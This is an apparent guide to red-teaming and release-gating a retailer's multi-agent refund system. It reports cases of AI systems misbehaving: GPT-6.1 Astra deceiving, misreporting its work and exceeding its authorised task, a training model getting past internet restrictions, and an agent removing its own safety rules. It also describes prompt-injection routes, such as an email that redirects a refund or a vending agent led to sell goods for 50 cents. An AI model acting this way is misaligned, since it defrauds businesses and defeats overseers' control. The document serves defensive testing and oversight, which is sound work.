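The two figures for GPT-5.6 measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. If attempts were independent, a 1.5% chance of success on each would give a 20% chance of at least one success in 15. The figure from Anthropic's report could therefore describe a model that resists single attacks better than OpenAI's figure suggests. Each company also has an interest in the result. Anthropic published a comparison that its own model won, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train the model it was testing, although it kept the test scenarios out of training.

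A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability to complete tasks. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5-Nano 8.4% of the time and against the larger GPT-5 26.3% of the time. But GPT-5-Nano completed only 21% of its ordinary tasks, as measured by code, while GPT-5 completed 63%. The smaller model may have failed at some of the attacker's tasks because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out.

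Attack success rates also depend on the software around the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The test also used Anthropic's browser software, which the retailer doesn't use.

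None of these benchmarks includes the retailer's payment service or its four agents, so it still has to attack its own system.

### Choosing the testers

| | Human testers | Automated attackers | Fixed suites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | High, since each exercise takes days of skilled work | Some setup, then cents or dollars per attempt | Low after the first setup |
| Coverage | A few routes in depth, including kinds of attack nobody listed | Thousands of variants on the routes and goals that someone specified | Only the stored attacks |
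| Repeatability | Low, because results depend on the person | Moderate, because the attacks differ each time | High, though the agents may still respond differently |
| Best use | Chains across agents, and tricks on staff | Sustained pressure on every known route | A check after every change |

In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants as a group broke every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nine months later, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had on scenarios from the follow-up competition. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as a major stage in training one of OpenAI's production models, so a retailer can't build an equivalent. But GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attacks when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues say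 people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also attacked a real business agent, a vending machine in OpenAI's office that sets its own prices and orders stock. After practising in a simulation, it got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The refund system has similar powers over money and customers' orders.

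Automated attackers need rules about what they may change, or they may succeed by editing something no real attacker could reach. OpenAI let GPT-Red alter only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules. Some attackers also learn between exercises, such as the one in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which keeps a memory of earlier successes and failures and can combine injections over several steps. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a commercial tool from the security company Dreadnode that reduces the programming further, because an operator states the aim in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the attacks. Someone at the retailer still has to decide which actions are forbidden.

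Testers vary greatly in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. For four of the five, a single participant had written every successful version. The retailer should therefore ask prospective testers what they have broken before. A sensible combination is two experienced people for a week, an automated attacker on every route, and a fixed test suite that grows with each exercise. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also describes human attackers as most valuable for models that already resist known attacks.

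### Containment tests and adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, the tester plays an outside party, such as a customer who can only send emails. In a containment test, the tester takes the place of the agent's model and chooses its tool calls directly, using the agent's credentials. This shows what a hijacked agent could do without the tester having to hijack it first. The system passes only if the payment service refuses every forbidden call, which is the criterion already set for severe outcomes.

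The retailer should run containment tests at the start of the gate, inside the isolated test environment, because repairing a failed limit changes the design and makes any earlier adversarial results out of date. It should repeat the containment tests whenever a permission changes. Adversarial tests must follow, because containment tests can't show how easily an email might lead an agent to misuse powers it legitimately has, such as the checker's power to approve refunds.

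### From single boundaries to chains

Darapaneni and colleagues divide the red-teaming of agents into five phases. The examples in the last column apply them to refunds.

| Phase | What testers do | Output | Refund example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability probing | Look for undeclared tools, wider settings and unexpected combinations | Declared and actual abilities, side by side | List every function the payment agent's key can call |
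| Boundary testing | Attack limits on authority, data, resources and time, directly and indirectly | A pass or fail for each boundary | Ask for $201, or for another customer's order |
| Multi-step chains | Plant something, trigger it and follow it across agents | A trace of each step | Plant a false "preference" and claim on it a month later |
| Tool-call fuzzing | Send malformed, extreme, injected or simultaneous values | A list of weaknesses in each tool | Send a negative amount, or two claims at once |
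| Control validation | Try to evade the filters, automatic stops and human reviewers | What each control stops and how attackers get past it | Keep many small refunds just under the daily cap |

Fuzzing tests one tool at a time, so it belongs before the chained attacks, just as individual validation comes before integration testing. For the chains, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests attacks in which early messages set up a false premise that later ones exploit, and attacks in which a compromised worker misleads the orchestrator.

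Capability probing deserves more time than it usually gets. In 2026 a law firm described on Mondaq its test of a consumer assistant that could run commands and use email. The testers agreed in advance on accounts, prohibited actions and conditions for stopping. Using only the chat window available to every customer, they gained full control of the agent's own computing environment and removed its written safety rules. The agent carried out much of this itself because its makers had instructed it to be resourceful.

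The firm repeatedly sees the same faults: safety rules that exist only as text the agent can edit, tools far broader than the product needs, badly stored passwords and keys, and cloud accounts with too many rights. Its account can't show how common these faults are, because the firm names no product, gives no success rates, and sells such tests. The refund agents can't run commands, which rules out the most serious part of this attack, but they could still have a function their builders have forgotten.

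Testers should record every attempt, including the failures. Each entry needs the exact attack text, every tool call, and the same handoff logs and snapshots as in integration testing. If testers can't explain a successful attack from the record, Darapaneni and colleagues treat it as two findings, one about the attack and one about the record.

The record also helps resolve disputed results. For payments, the ledger shows whether an attack worked. In other cases, such as a leaked fact in a reply, a model might have to judge success. Its verdict needs checking, because Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled. In *INFUSE*, a model judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, while coded checks found 15.4%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested for forbidden text instead of hijacking, counted a success only if at least four of five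 judging models from different companies confirmed it.

### Rating findings by consequence

CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. An average success rate gives these tasks equal weight, so the retailer should first assess how much harm each attack could do, then how often it succeeds.

| Rating | Consequence | Effect on release |
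| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | An attacker can cause a forbidden action | Blocks release, even after a single success |
| High | Losses could exceed the accepted limit, or nobody would notice them | Blocks release until a repair passes its retest |
| Medium | Losses are visible, limited and within the accepted level | The person whose budget bears them may accept the finding in writing |
| Low | No loss of money or personal data | Goes on the repair list |

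A difficult attack can still be critical. If it works once in 500 tries, an attacker can automate the attempts. The access required matters more than the difficulty, since an attack that only two trusted employees could carry out is less urgent than one any customer could. But testers should record difficulty and access separately, because a team under pressure can convince itself that almost any attack is unrealistic.

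If an agent follows an attacker's instruction but ordinary code stops the payment, the failure does not block release, provided the code has passed its containment test. The designers assumed that such instructions would sometimes work. Testers should still report the failure, because one of the system's defences did not hold and the next change to the code may remove the other.

Release should also wait if testers left any forbidden action untested, or if they can't reconstruct how a successful attack worked. Here are two invented findings for the refund system.

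| Field | Finding 1 | Finding 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | The system sent a $40 refund to an account not on file | The checker approved a false claim that a cheap item had arrived broken |
| Route | An email gave new account details. When the payment to the old card failed, the payment agent asked the orchestrator for help, received those details and used a "resend" function | An emotional email from the customer who placed the order |
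| Success | 3 of 60 attempts | 6 of 200 attempts; a plain lie worked in 5 of 200 |
| Cause | The block on new accounts covered the refund function but not the resend function, and the map of handoffs omitted the request for help | The checker has only the customer's word |
| Worst case | $20,000 a day, up to the cap | $50 per order, because the policy requires a return for anything dearer |
| Rating | Critical | Medium |
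| Decision | Blocks release | Accepted for three months by the head of payments |
| Action | Remove the resend function, let staff handle failed refunds, and check the account on every payment | Lock an order after five rejected claims and count these refunds towards the 1% limit |

The flaw in the first finding would allow a thief to buy goods with a stolen card and have the refund sent to their own account. The retailer could then lose the money twice, once through the refund and again when the card's owner disputes the purchase. Capability probing had already revealed the resend function, and a containment test had shown that it accepted any account, which alone was enough to block release. The successful emails showed that an ordinary customer could exploit the flaw.

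The head of payments can estimate the effect of the second finding. Suppose 100 dishonest customers a month each use all five tries. If each try independently has a 3% chance of success, about 14 customers would succeed, costing at most $700. But the sample is small, and the true chance could be nearly 6%. About 27 customers would then succeed, using up more than a quarter of the 100 wrong refunds that the retailer accepts. The approval should therefore end early if the retailer sees more such claims in live use than expected.

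### Repairing and retesting

The easiest repair for the first finding would be a filter that rejects emails with new account details. It would stop the three emails that worked, but probably not a fourth that gave the details in a picture or called them a "reference number". The better repair removes the function and checks the account in ordinary code. Because this changes a permission and a handoff, the system has to go back to design review first.

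The retest should begin with the old attack, repeated many times. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, and many did not work every time. By the zero-failure rule, the old email must fail 59 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it now works less than 5% of the time. For this finding, calling the payment service directly with a new account is faster and gives better evidence than repeating the email.

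Testers then need new attacks, written by people who know about the repair. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted every stored human attack from the follow-up competition, but the table of 2026 results shows that other attacks still got through. The retailer can also keep a third of its successful attacks secret from the builders. If the repaired system stops the attacks the builders saw but not the secret ones, the builders have not repaired the underlying flaw. Once the builders have seen the secret attacks, those belong in the fixed suite, and the next exercise needs new secret ones.

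### When a clean report reflects a weak attacker

If no attack succeeds, the system may be secure or the testing may have been poor. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers can't prove a defence robust; they can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Anyone judging a clean report therefore has to examine how hard the testers tried.

Judging a red-team result starts with the number of attempts. In the follow-up competition, participants found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, but only 0.5% of all attempts worked. At that average rate, a tester would have a 61% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts. The number of successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers never reached a point where they had found everything.

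The result also depends on which models the attacks have already broken. None of the stored attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A strong model can therefore pass a suite built from attacks on weak models even though better attackers would break it. The retailer should ask which models a vendor's attacks have broken and when.

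The most direct check is to give the same testers a deliberately weakened copy of the system. The retailer might switch off the lookup in the returns desk's system and remove the limit on new accounts, without telling the testers which controls are missing. If the testers succeed in 100 of 500 attempts on the weakened copy and in none of 500 on the real system, the controls are clearly stopping attacks that these testers know how to make. If they succeed only twice on the weakened copy, a clean result on the real system is weak evidence that the controls work, because testers with that success rate would fail in all 500 attempts about 13% of the time even if the controls did nothing.

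## The release decision: human oversight, monitoring, staged rollout and repeat testing

The red-team report is one of several results, and they don't all support the same decision. Suppose the 299 replayed requests produced no wrong refunds, so the system meets the 1% criterion. The failure injections suggest that the reader's mistakes alone will cause 30 to 80 wrong refunds a month, depending on which mistakes it makes. The red team expects another 14 to 27 from customers who lie about broken items. The total is 44 to 107 a month, and the retailer accepts at most 100.

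The system has passed its tests, but releasing it to every customer would be risky. It would be better to let it handle a tenth of the requests. Even at the top of the range, it would then make about 11 wrong refunds a month, costing at most $2,200, and the retailer would soon learn which end of the range is more accurate.

### What the release file contains

Whoever decides needs the evidence in one place:

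- the exact version of every model, instruction, tool and permission that the testers examined
- each pass criterion, the date someone fixed it, and every attempt to meet it, including failed ones
- open findings, each with the person who accepted it and the date on which the acceptance ends
- the residual risk in refunds and dollars, for a normal month and for the worst day
- results of the oversight check and of a drill in which staff stop the system
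- the conditions for giving the agents more freedom or taking it away

The list of versions is where teams most often make mistakes. If a developer makes even a small fix after the red-team exercise, the retailer will be releasing a version that nobody has tested. A script can compare the list with the software that is ready to go live and stop the release if they differ.

The head of payments signs for the financial loss but can't sign for a leak of customers' data, because the leak would harm other people and the company would bear the legal duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. For the refund system, that means naming an owner for privacy risk as well as one for financial risk before either has to sign.

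Accepted findings need an end date that is enforced automatically. The head of payments accepted the risk of false claims about cheap broken items for three months. If the deadline only triggers a reminder email, the exception will probably become permanent. Instead, the approval store could require a person to confirm approvals of these claims from that date, unless the head of payments renews the exception based on live results.

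Terminal 3, a data privacy company featured in IMDA's framework, uses this principle for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use, caps the bank transfer and covers only that pay cycle. The company's own account includes no figures on failures, but the mechanism is easy to copy.

### Who can block and who can only comment

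An organisation chart often doesn't show whether a reviewer can block a release or only comment on it. A reviewer can block a release if it can't proceed without their agreement, for example because the deployment software requires their signature. If they can only comment, the project manager may launch despite any objections in their memo.

| Role | Power | Typical reason to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
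| Head of payments | Accepts or refuses the financial risk | Expected losses exceed the limit |
| Lead validator | Blocks until a failed criterion passes a repeat test | The checker decides without opening the policy |
| Security lead | Blocks while a critical finding is open | A refund can go to an account not on file |
| Customer service manager | Blocks if staff can't handle the approvals | The queue grows faster than people can clear it |
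| Project manager | Comments | Delay would cost sales |

Comment-only roles are sometimes appropriate. PwC Singapore told IMDA that, for agents that draft sections of internal reports, its technology risk team supports the risk assessment and advises on controls, while the owner of the use case stays accountable. The description mentions no power for the risk team to stop a release. That may be enough for report drafts, because a specialist reviews each one before anyone relies on it, but most of the retailer's refunds go out without such a review.

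A chief executive may still need to overrule a decision to block a release, perhaps because a validator has misread a criterion. The override should be in writing, have an end date, and make the chief executive responsible for the risk. An assessor can check whether a reviewer has the power to block a release in practice by asking when the reviewer last did so and what happened next.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

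On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

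The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. An average over all tests could have hidden that risk. The pause came at an inconvenient time, a day before the company's developer conference, which is some evidence that the people responsible for safety could delay a launch.

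In this case, OpenAI judged a model's general behavior rather than a business system, and nobody there tested whether the model would pay refunds correctly. The public record also doesn't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a criterion OpenAI had set beforehand or whether managers decided after seeing the results.

Another weakness of comparing a model with its predecessor is that the predecessor may not be a safe baseline. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. The retailer should therefore also apply an absolute limit whenever it compares a model with the last version.

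OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the model's performance on professional work but not its results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did worse on. A retailer that wants to switch to the new model has to run its own tests.

### Which actions need a person's approval

The gate in the *Multi-Agent Governance Framework* requires defined human review points on all high-risk decision paths. A team can define a review point in one line of a document, so the check should also confirm that the review works.

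IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. In the refund system, the payment service applies these rules, because a cleverly written email might cause the orchestrator to skip approval for every refund.

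| Action | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund above $200 | Refund clerk | Order, delivery date, original email, policy clause, earlier refunds | No payment; the customer hears about the delay |
| Refund after day 30 | Returns desk | The item itself and the inspection record | No payment |
| Damage the checker can't judge | Customer service | Original email and any photographs | The case waits |
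| Refund that the customer's card rejects | Payments staff | The bank's reply and verified contact details | The money stays with the retailer |
| Change to the returns policy | Policy owner and a colleague | Old and new text side by side | The old policy applies |

The last column follows IMDA's advice to deny an action by default when the people who approve it are unreachable.

### Time and information to refuse

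If 8% of the 10,000 monthly requests exceed $200, the clerks have 800 to review. At three minutes each, that takes 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of a full-time job. The other referrals add 50 hours if there are 500 of them and each takes six minutes.

The average time available per review doesn't show how little time clerks have in busy weeks. If requests triple in January while the clerks still have 40 hours for large refunds, each review gets one minute instead of three. The retailer can bring in more staff or let customers wait, but it should decide before January, because a clerk with a long queue will take the fastest option, which is to approve the refund.

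Requiring more approvals can also make oversight worse. If lowering the limit to $100 sent 20% of requests to staff, the reviews would take 100 hours, and most of the additional ones would be routine. Two organisations reduce the number of approvals without removing every control. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A user can approve a type of command permanently, but the software requires approval again if a later command looks riskier. At GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developers can let agents run some commands in a sandbox without approving each one.

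The reviewer also needs facts that the agents didn't write. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with extras such as a confidence score. The orchestrator could write a short summary, but it might repeat a customer's false claim that the returns desk had confirmed the damage. Ordinary code can build the request from the order database and show the original email next to it. The confidence score is worth testing separately, because an agent that has accepted a false claim may still report high confidence.

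Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If a clerk can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the screen encourages approval.

### Automation bias and planted requests

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Long experience therefore gave only partial protection. Clerks checking refunds against orders may do better, because that task is easier than reading a mammogram.

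In Anthropic's data on its own agents, experienced users let more actions through automatically than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work for programming, where a person can stop the agent and undo a change, but it doesn't suit a payment that takes a second and can't be reversed.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, because a low override rate or very quick answers may mean that reviewers approve without looking. A median of 20 seconds for a three-minute check is a clear warning. The override rate is harder to interpret because it also falls when the agents improve. A careful clerk would refuse 2% of the 800 large refunds if 16 were wrong, but only 0.25% if better agents got two wrong, and that low rate could be mistaken for carelessness.

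The retailer can settle the question by planting bad requests, because it knows the right answer to each one. Before launch, it can mix 30 of them into 600 replayed requests and have the clerks work through the queue at normal speed, which takes about 32 hours in all. The bad requests should be rare, like the failure injections, and varied: an amount above the item's price, another customer's order, a delivery date outside the policy, a remark that a manager has already agreed.

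The retailer's pass criterion might be 95% confidence that the clerks miss fewer than 15% of such requests, which they would meet if they missed one of the 30. If they miss four, the measured rate is 13%, but the true rate could be as high as 28%. With 16 wrong proposals a month, between two and five would get through, each worth more than $200. The retailer should then give the clerks more time or better information and repeat the test with new cases.

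After launch, five planted requests a month are enough to reveal a sharp drop in clerks' attention. The payment service keeps a hidden list of these requests and refuses to pay them even if a clerk approves. Clerks should know that the retailer plants requests, and the retailer should respond to the results by changing the screen or the workload before blaming anyone.

### Monitoring and its thresholds

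Bagheri's last gate requires monitoring of each agent and of the whole system. The *Multi-Agent Governance Framework* gives alert thresholds, several of which suit the refund system poorly. It gives no reasons for them, so they are only examples, and each organisation has to justify the thresholds it uses.

| Measure | Bagheri's example | Difficulty for refunds | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
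| Completed tasks | A drop of more than 10% from the baseline | A checker that approves everything completes more tasks | Alert on a rise too |
| Delay between agents | The slowest 1% of handoffs exceed an agreed time | A slow refund rarely does harm | Alert when approvals expire unpaid |
| Agent errors | A rate above 1% | At 14 requests an hour, one error is already 7% | Count errors over 300 cases |
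| Goal drift | Each user sets a threshold | There is no number to start from | Replay 200 borderline claims every week |
| Cost of model use | More than 150% of the daily budget | At 10 cents a request, the whole budget is about $33 a day | Keep it as a sign of endless loops |
| Referrals to people | A rise of more than 20% in a week | At 15% a week, referrals double in five weeks with no alert | Compare with the launch month, and alert on falls |

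The 1% error threshold measures something different from the retailer's own limit, though the two look similar. Software can count failed calls and rejected forms as they happen, but not wrong refunds, because a wrong refund looks like a successful one. Staff have to find wrong refunds by auditing a random sample.

Auditing 300 refunds a month takes 15 hours. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the sample will contain three errors on average. With the alert set at seven errors, a system at the 1% limit would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of months, and a rise to 3% would be caught in about four months out of five. Setting the alert at four would catch more increases, but a system at the limit would then trigger it in roughly one month out of three.

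To detect goal drift, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. For the checker, comparing its decisions on a set of 200 borderline claims with the agreed decisions is easier than comparing written objectives. If about 4 of the 200 decisions normally change from one week to the next, 10 or more changes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

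Each agent also needs its own measure. The retailer might track how often the reader marks a date as unknown, what share of claims the checker approves, how many handoffs the orchestrator uses per case, and how many of the payment agent's calls the payment service refuses. The retailer should promptly look into any refused payment to an unknown account, even though no money was lost, because someone may be attacking the system.

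Staff learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. If the retailer checks 24 measures every day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about seven false alarms a month. IMDA advises deciding beforehand what each alert should trigger, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt. Before launch, testers can install in staging a checker that approves everything, then see whether the alert reaches a person who knows what to do. This test would catch an alert that is configured correctly but goes to a former employee's inbox.

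### Stopping the system and going back

OpenAI's incident of 20 September, in which a model in training got past its internet restrictions, shows why teams need to practise stopping a system. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In that time, the refund system would handle about 35 requests, worth up to $7,000, and a malfunctioning payment agent could reach the daily cap.

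The readiness check in the test environment tested whether revoking the payment agent's credentials works. The drill before launch also tests how people respond. Someone triggers a realistic alert at three on a Sunday morning and times how long payments take to stop. The employee on call must be allowed to stop the system without asking a manager, and a few alerts, such as one for a payment without a matching approval, should revoke the credentials automatically.

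If the retailer stops the agents, staff have to handle 333 requests a day. At three minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, so the retailer needs two or three people who can do it. IMDA warns that employees may lose the skills to run a process by hand once agents have taken it over. Processing refunds by hand for one day every month would keep staff in practice and show whether the instructions still match the system.

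Rollback means restoring the last version that worked, including its instructions and any model, tools or permissions that changed with them. The faulty version may also have left false entries in case records and issued approvals that are still valid. Testers should therefore roll back in staging with 20 cases in progress, then check that the payment service rejects every approval from the withdrawn version and that one agent or person is responsible for each case. Rollback doesn't recover money already paid out. If the model's vendor has retired the old version, the retailer can't roll back, and staff have to take over.

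### From pilot to full operation

A staged rollout limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. GovTech began its rollout of AI coding assistants in October 2025 by giving two of them to its own developers, whom it could train. The assistants could be used only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging, tried out a controlled way to connect such tools, and had a red team test the safeguards. By the time of IMDA's framework, it was beginning a second phase that would add developers in other agencies and later outside contractors. The published account includes lessons from the first phase but no error rate that GovTech had to reach before expanding the rollout.

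OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by customer and by capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, while only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities. A stage of a few days can reveal crashes and obvious misuse, but it's too short to reveal problems with refunds, because a bank may need weeks to report a disputed payment.

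The retailer can't train its customers, so it has to limit the requests and amounts instead.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Human check | Condition for widening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Decide but not pay | Staff decide each case before seeing the agents' answer | No wrong approval in 299 cases |
| Pilot | Refund up to $50 on a random 10% of requests | Staff audit every refund the next day | At most one wrong refund in 473, then 45 days for late complaints |
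| Extension | Refund up to $100 on half of the requests | Staff audit 300 refunds a month | Two months with fewer than seven errors in each sample |
| Full operation | Refund up to $200 on all requests | Staff audit 300 refunds a month | None; the approval lapses after a year |

In the shadow stage, staff decide first so that the agents' answer can't influence them. In the pilot, if 600 of the 1,000 requests end in an automatic refund, there will be about 20 refunds a day, and the 473 cases to be audited will take about 24 days to accumulate. The daily cap on refunds should be lower in smaller stages. At an average of $25, the pilot's refunds come to about $500 a day, so a cap of $1,000 leaves room for ordinary variation.

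Good results on $50 refunds are weak evidence about $200 refunds, because customers claiming more money may write longer emails and have more reason to lie. The pilot probably also attracts few fraudsters, because they won't have heard that a program pays the claims. The retailer therefore has to keep watching for attacks after each increase, even if it saw few or none in the previous stage.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand a system and when to reduce its autonomy and access. Expanding the system should require the same signatures as the first release, but the employee on call should be able to restrict it alone. If the agents carry out any forbidden action, they lose the ability to make payments. If an audit finds seven wrong refunds in 300, the agents return to the previous stage until someone has found the cause.

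### Which changes reopen which gates

The earlier rule was to return to the earliest gate whose evidence a change has invalidated. Applied to common changes, it gives this table.

| Change | Return to | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Individual validation of every agent that uses it | Integration tests, failure injections, stored and new attacks, and the oversight check if referrals change |
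| Reworded prompt | Individual validation of that agent | Integration tests and stored attacks |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | Design review | Validation of the agents that use it, integration tests, and attacks through the tool |
| Wider permission | Design review | Containment tests, then every later gate that relied on the old limit |
| New agent | Design review | All gates, since the new agent changes who can influence a payment |
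| New data source | Design review, to establish who can write to it | Validation of the agents that read it, integration tests, and attacks through that source |

After each repeat test, someone updates the release file, and a change that affects payments starts again in the pilot. IMDA also wants reviews when the business or the law changes or when performance drops, even if no developer has changed the system. For example, if the returns period gets shorter, the checker goes back to validation.

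IMDA would allow lighter review for minor changes and gives prompt refinements as an example. This is reasonable when a refinement only makes a greeting more polite, but risky when it can affect an agent's decisions. The short sentence that copied the 30-day rule into the checker's instructions made the checker skip the policy. The retailer should classify a change by the decisions it can affect, not by its length.

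### Gates for systems that keep changing

Critics can fairly object that gates suit software that stays the same between releases. Vendors update models, agents store new memories, and customers learn which phrases work, so a month after launch the system may differ from the one that was approved. The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance went wrong partly because its owners evaluated its permissions only at the initial deployment.

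The earlier controls on model versions, stored memories and tool descriptions help by reducing the changes that go unnoticed. The remaining changes are mostly in the customers, and no gate can prevent those. Audits and the weekly borderline claims can detect their effects, and the payment service's limits still apply.

Repeating the tests also costs less than the objection assumes. The replayed requests and the 2,920 attack attempts together cost about $320 and can run overnight. The main constraint is people's time. If developers change prompts five times a week and each change takes half a day to review, a reviewer spends half of every week on this work. Combining the changes into one weekly release reduces the reviewing, but if a test fails, the team has to work out which of the five changes caused it.

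The objection is strongest for agents that rewrite their own instructions or learn from every case, because nobody can repeat the gates after each change. A company that wants such an agent must rely much more on hard limits and monitoring. For refunds, the simplest course is to forbid self-modification.

### When gates become paperwork

A more cynical criticism is that gates become paperwork that people fill in after the decision is made. Banks' experience with model validation, which led to heavy spending on documentation, gives this some support. There is little public evidence on how companies release agents. IMDA's cases come from organisations that volunteered them, so they show what careful companies say they do, not what is typical. Free Press Journal calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Refusals could be rare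 because most models deserve release, because companies keep refusals private, or because their gates rarely stop a release.

A retailer can check its own gates by counting how many reviews over the past year led to a repair, a narrower release or a refusal. If 20 releases passed without a change, the builders may be excellent, or the reviewers may be signing release files without reading them. The retailer can find out by giving reviewers a deliberately flawed file, such as one with a model version that differs from the one the testers used and an exception that expired last week.

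The remedy is usually to require fewer documents, each with a reader who needs it. The head of payments needs the expected losses, the employee on call needs the stop procedure, and the next validator needs the failed cases. If nobody can name a decision that depends on a document's contents, the retailer can drop that document from the gate.
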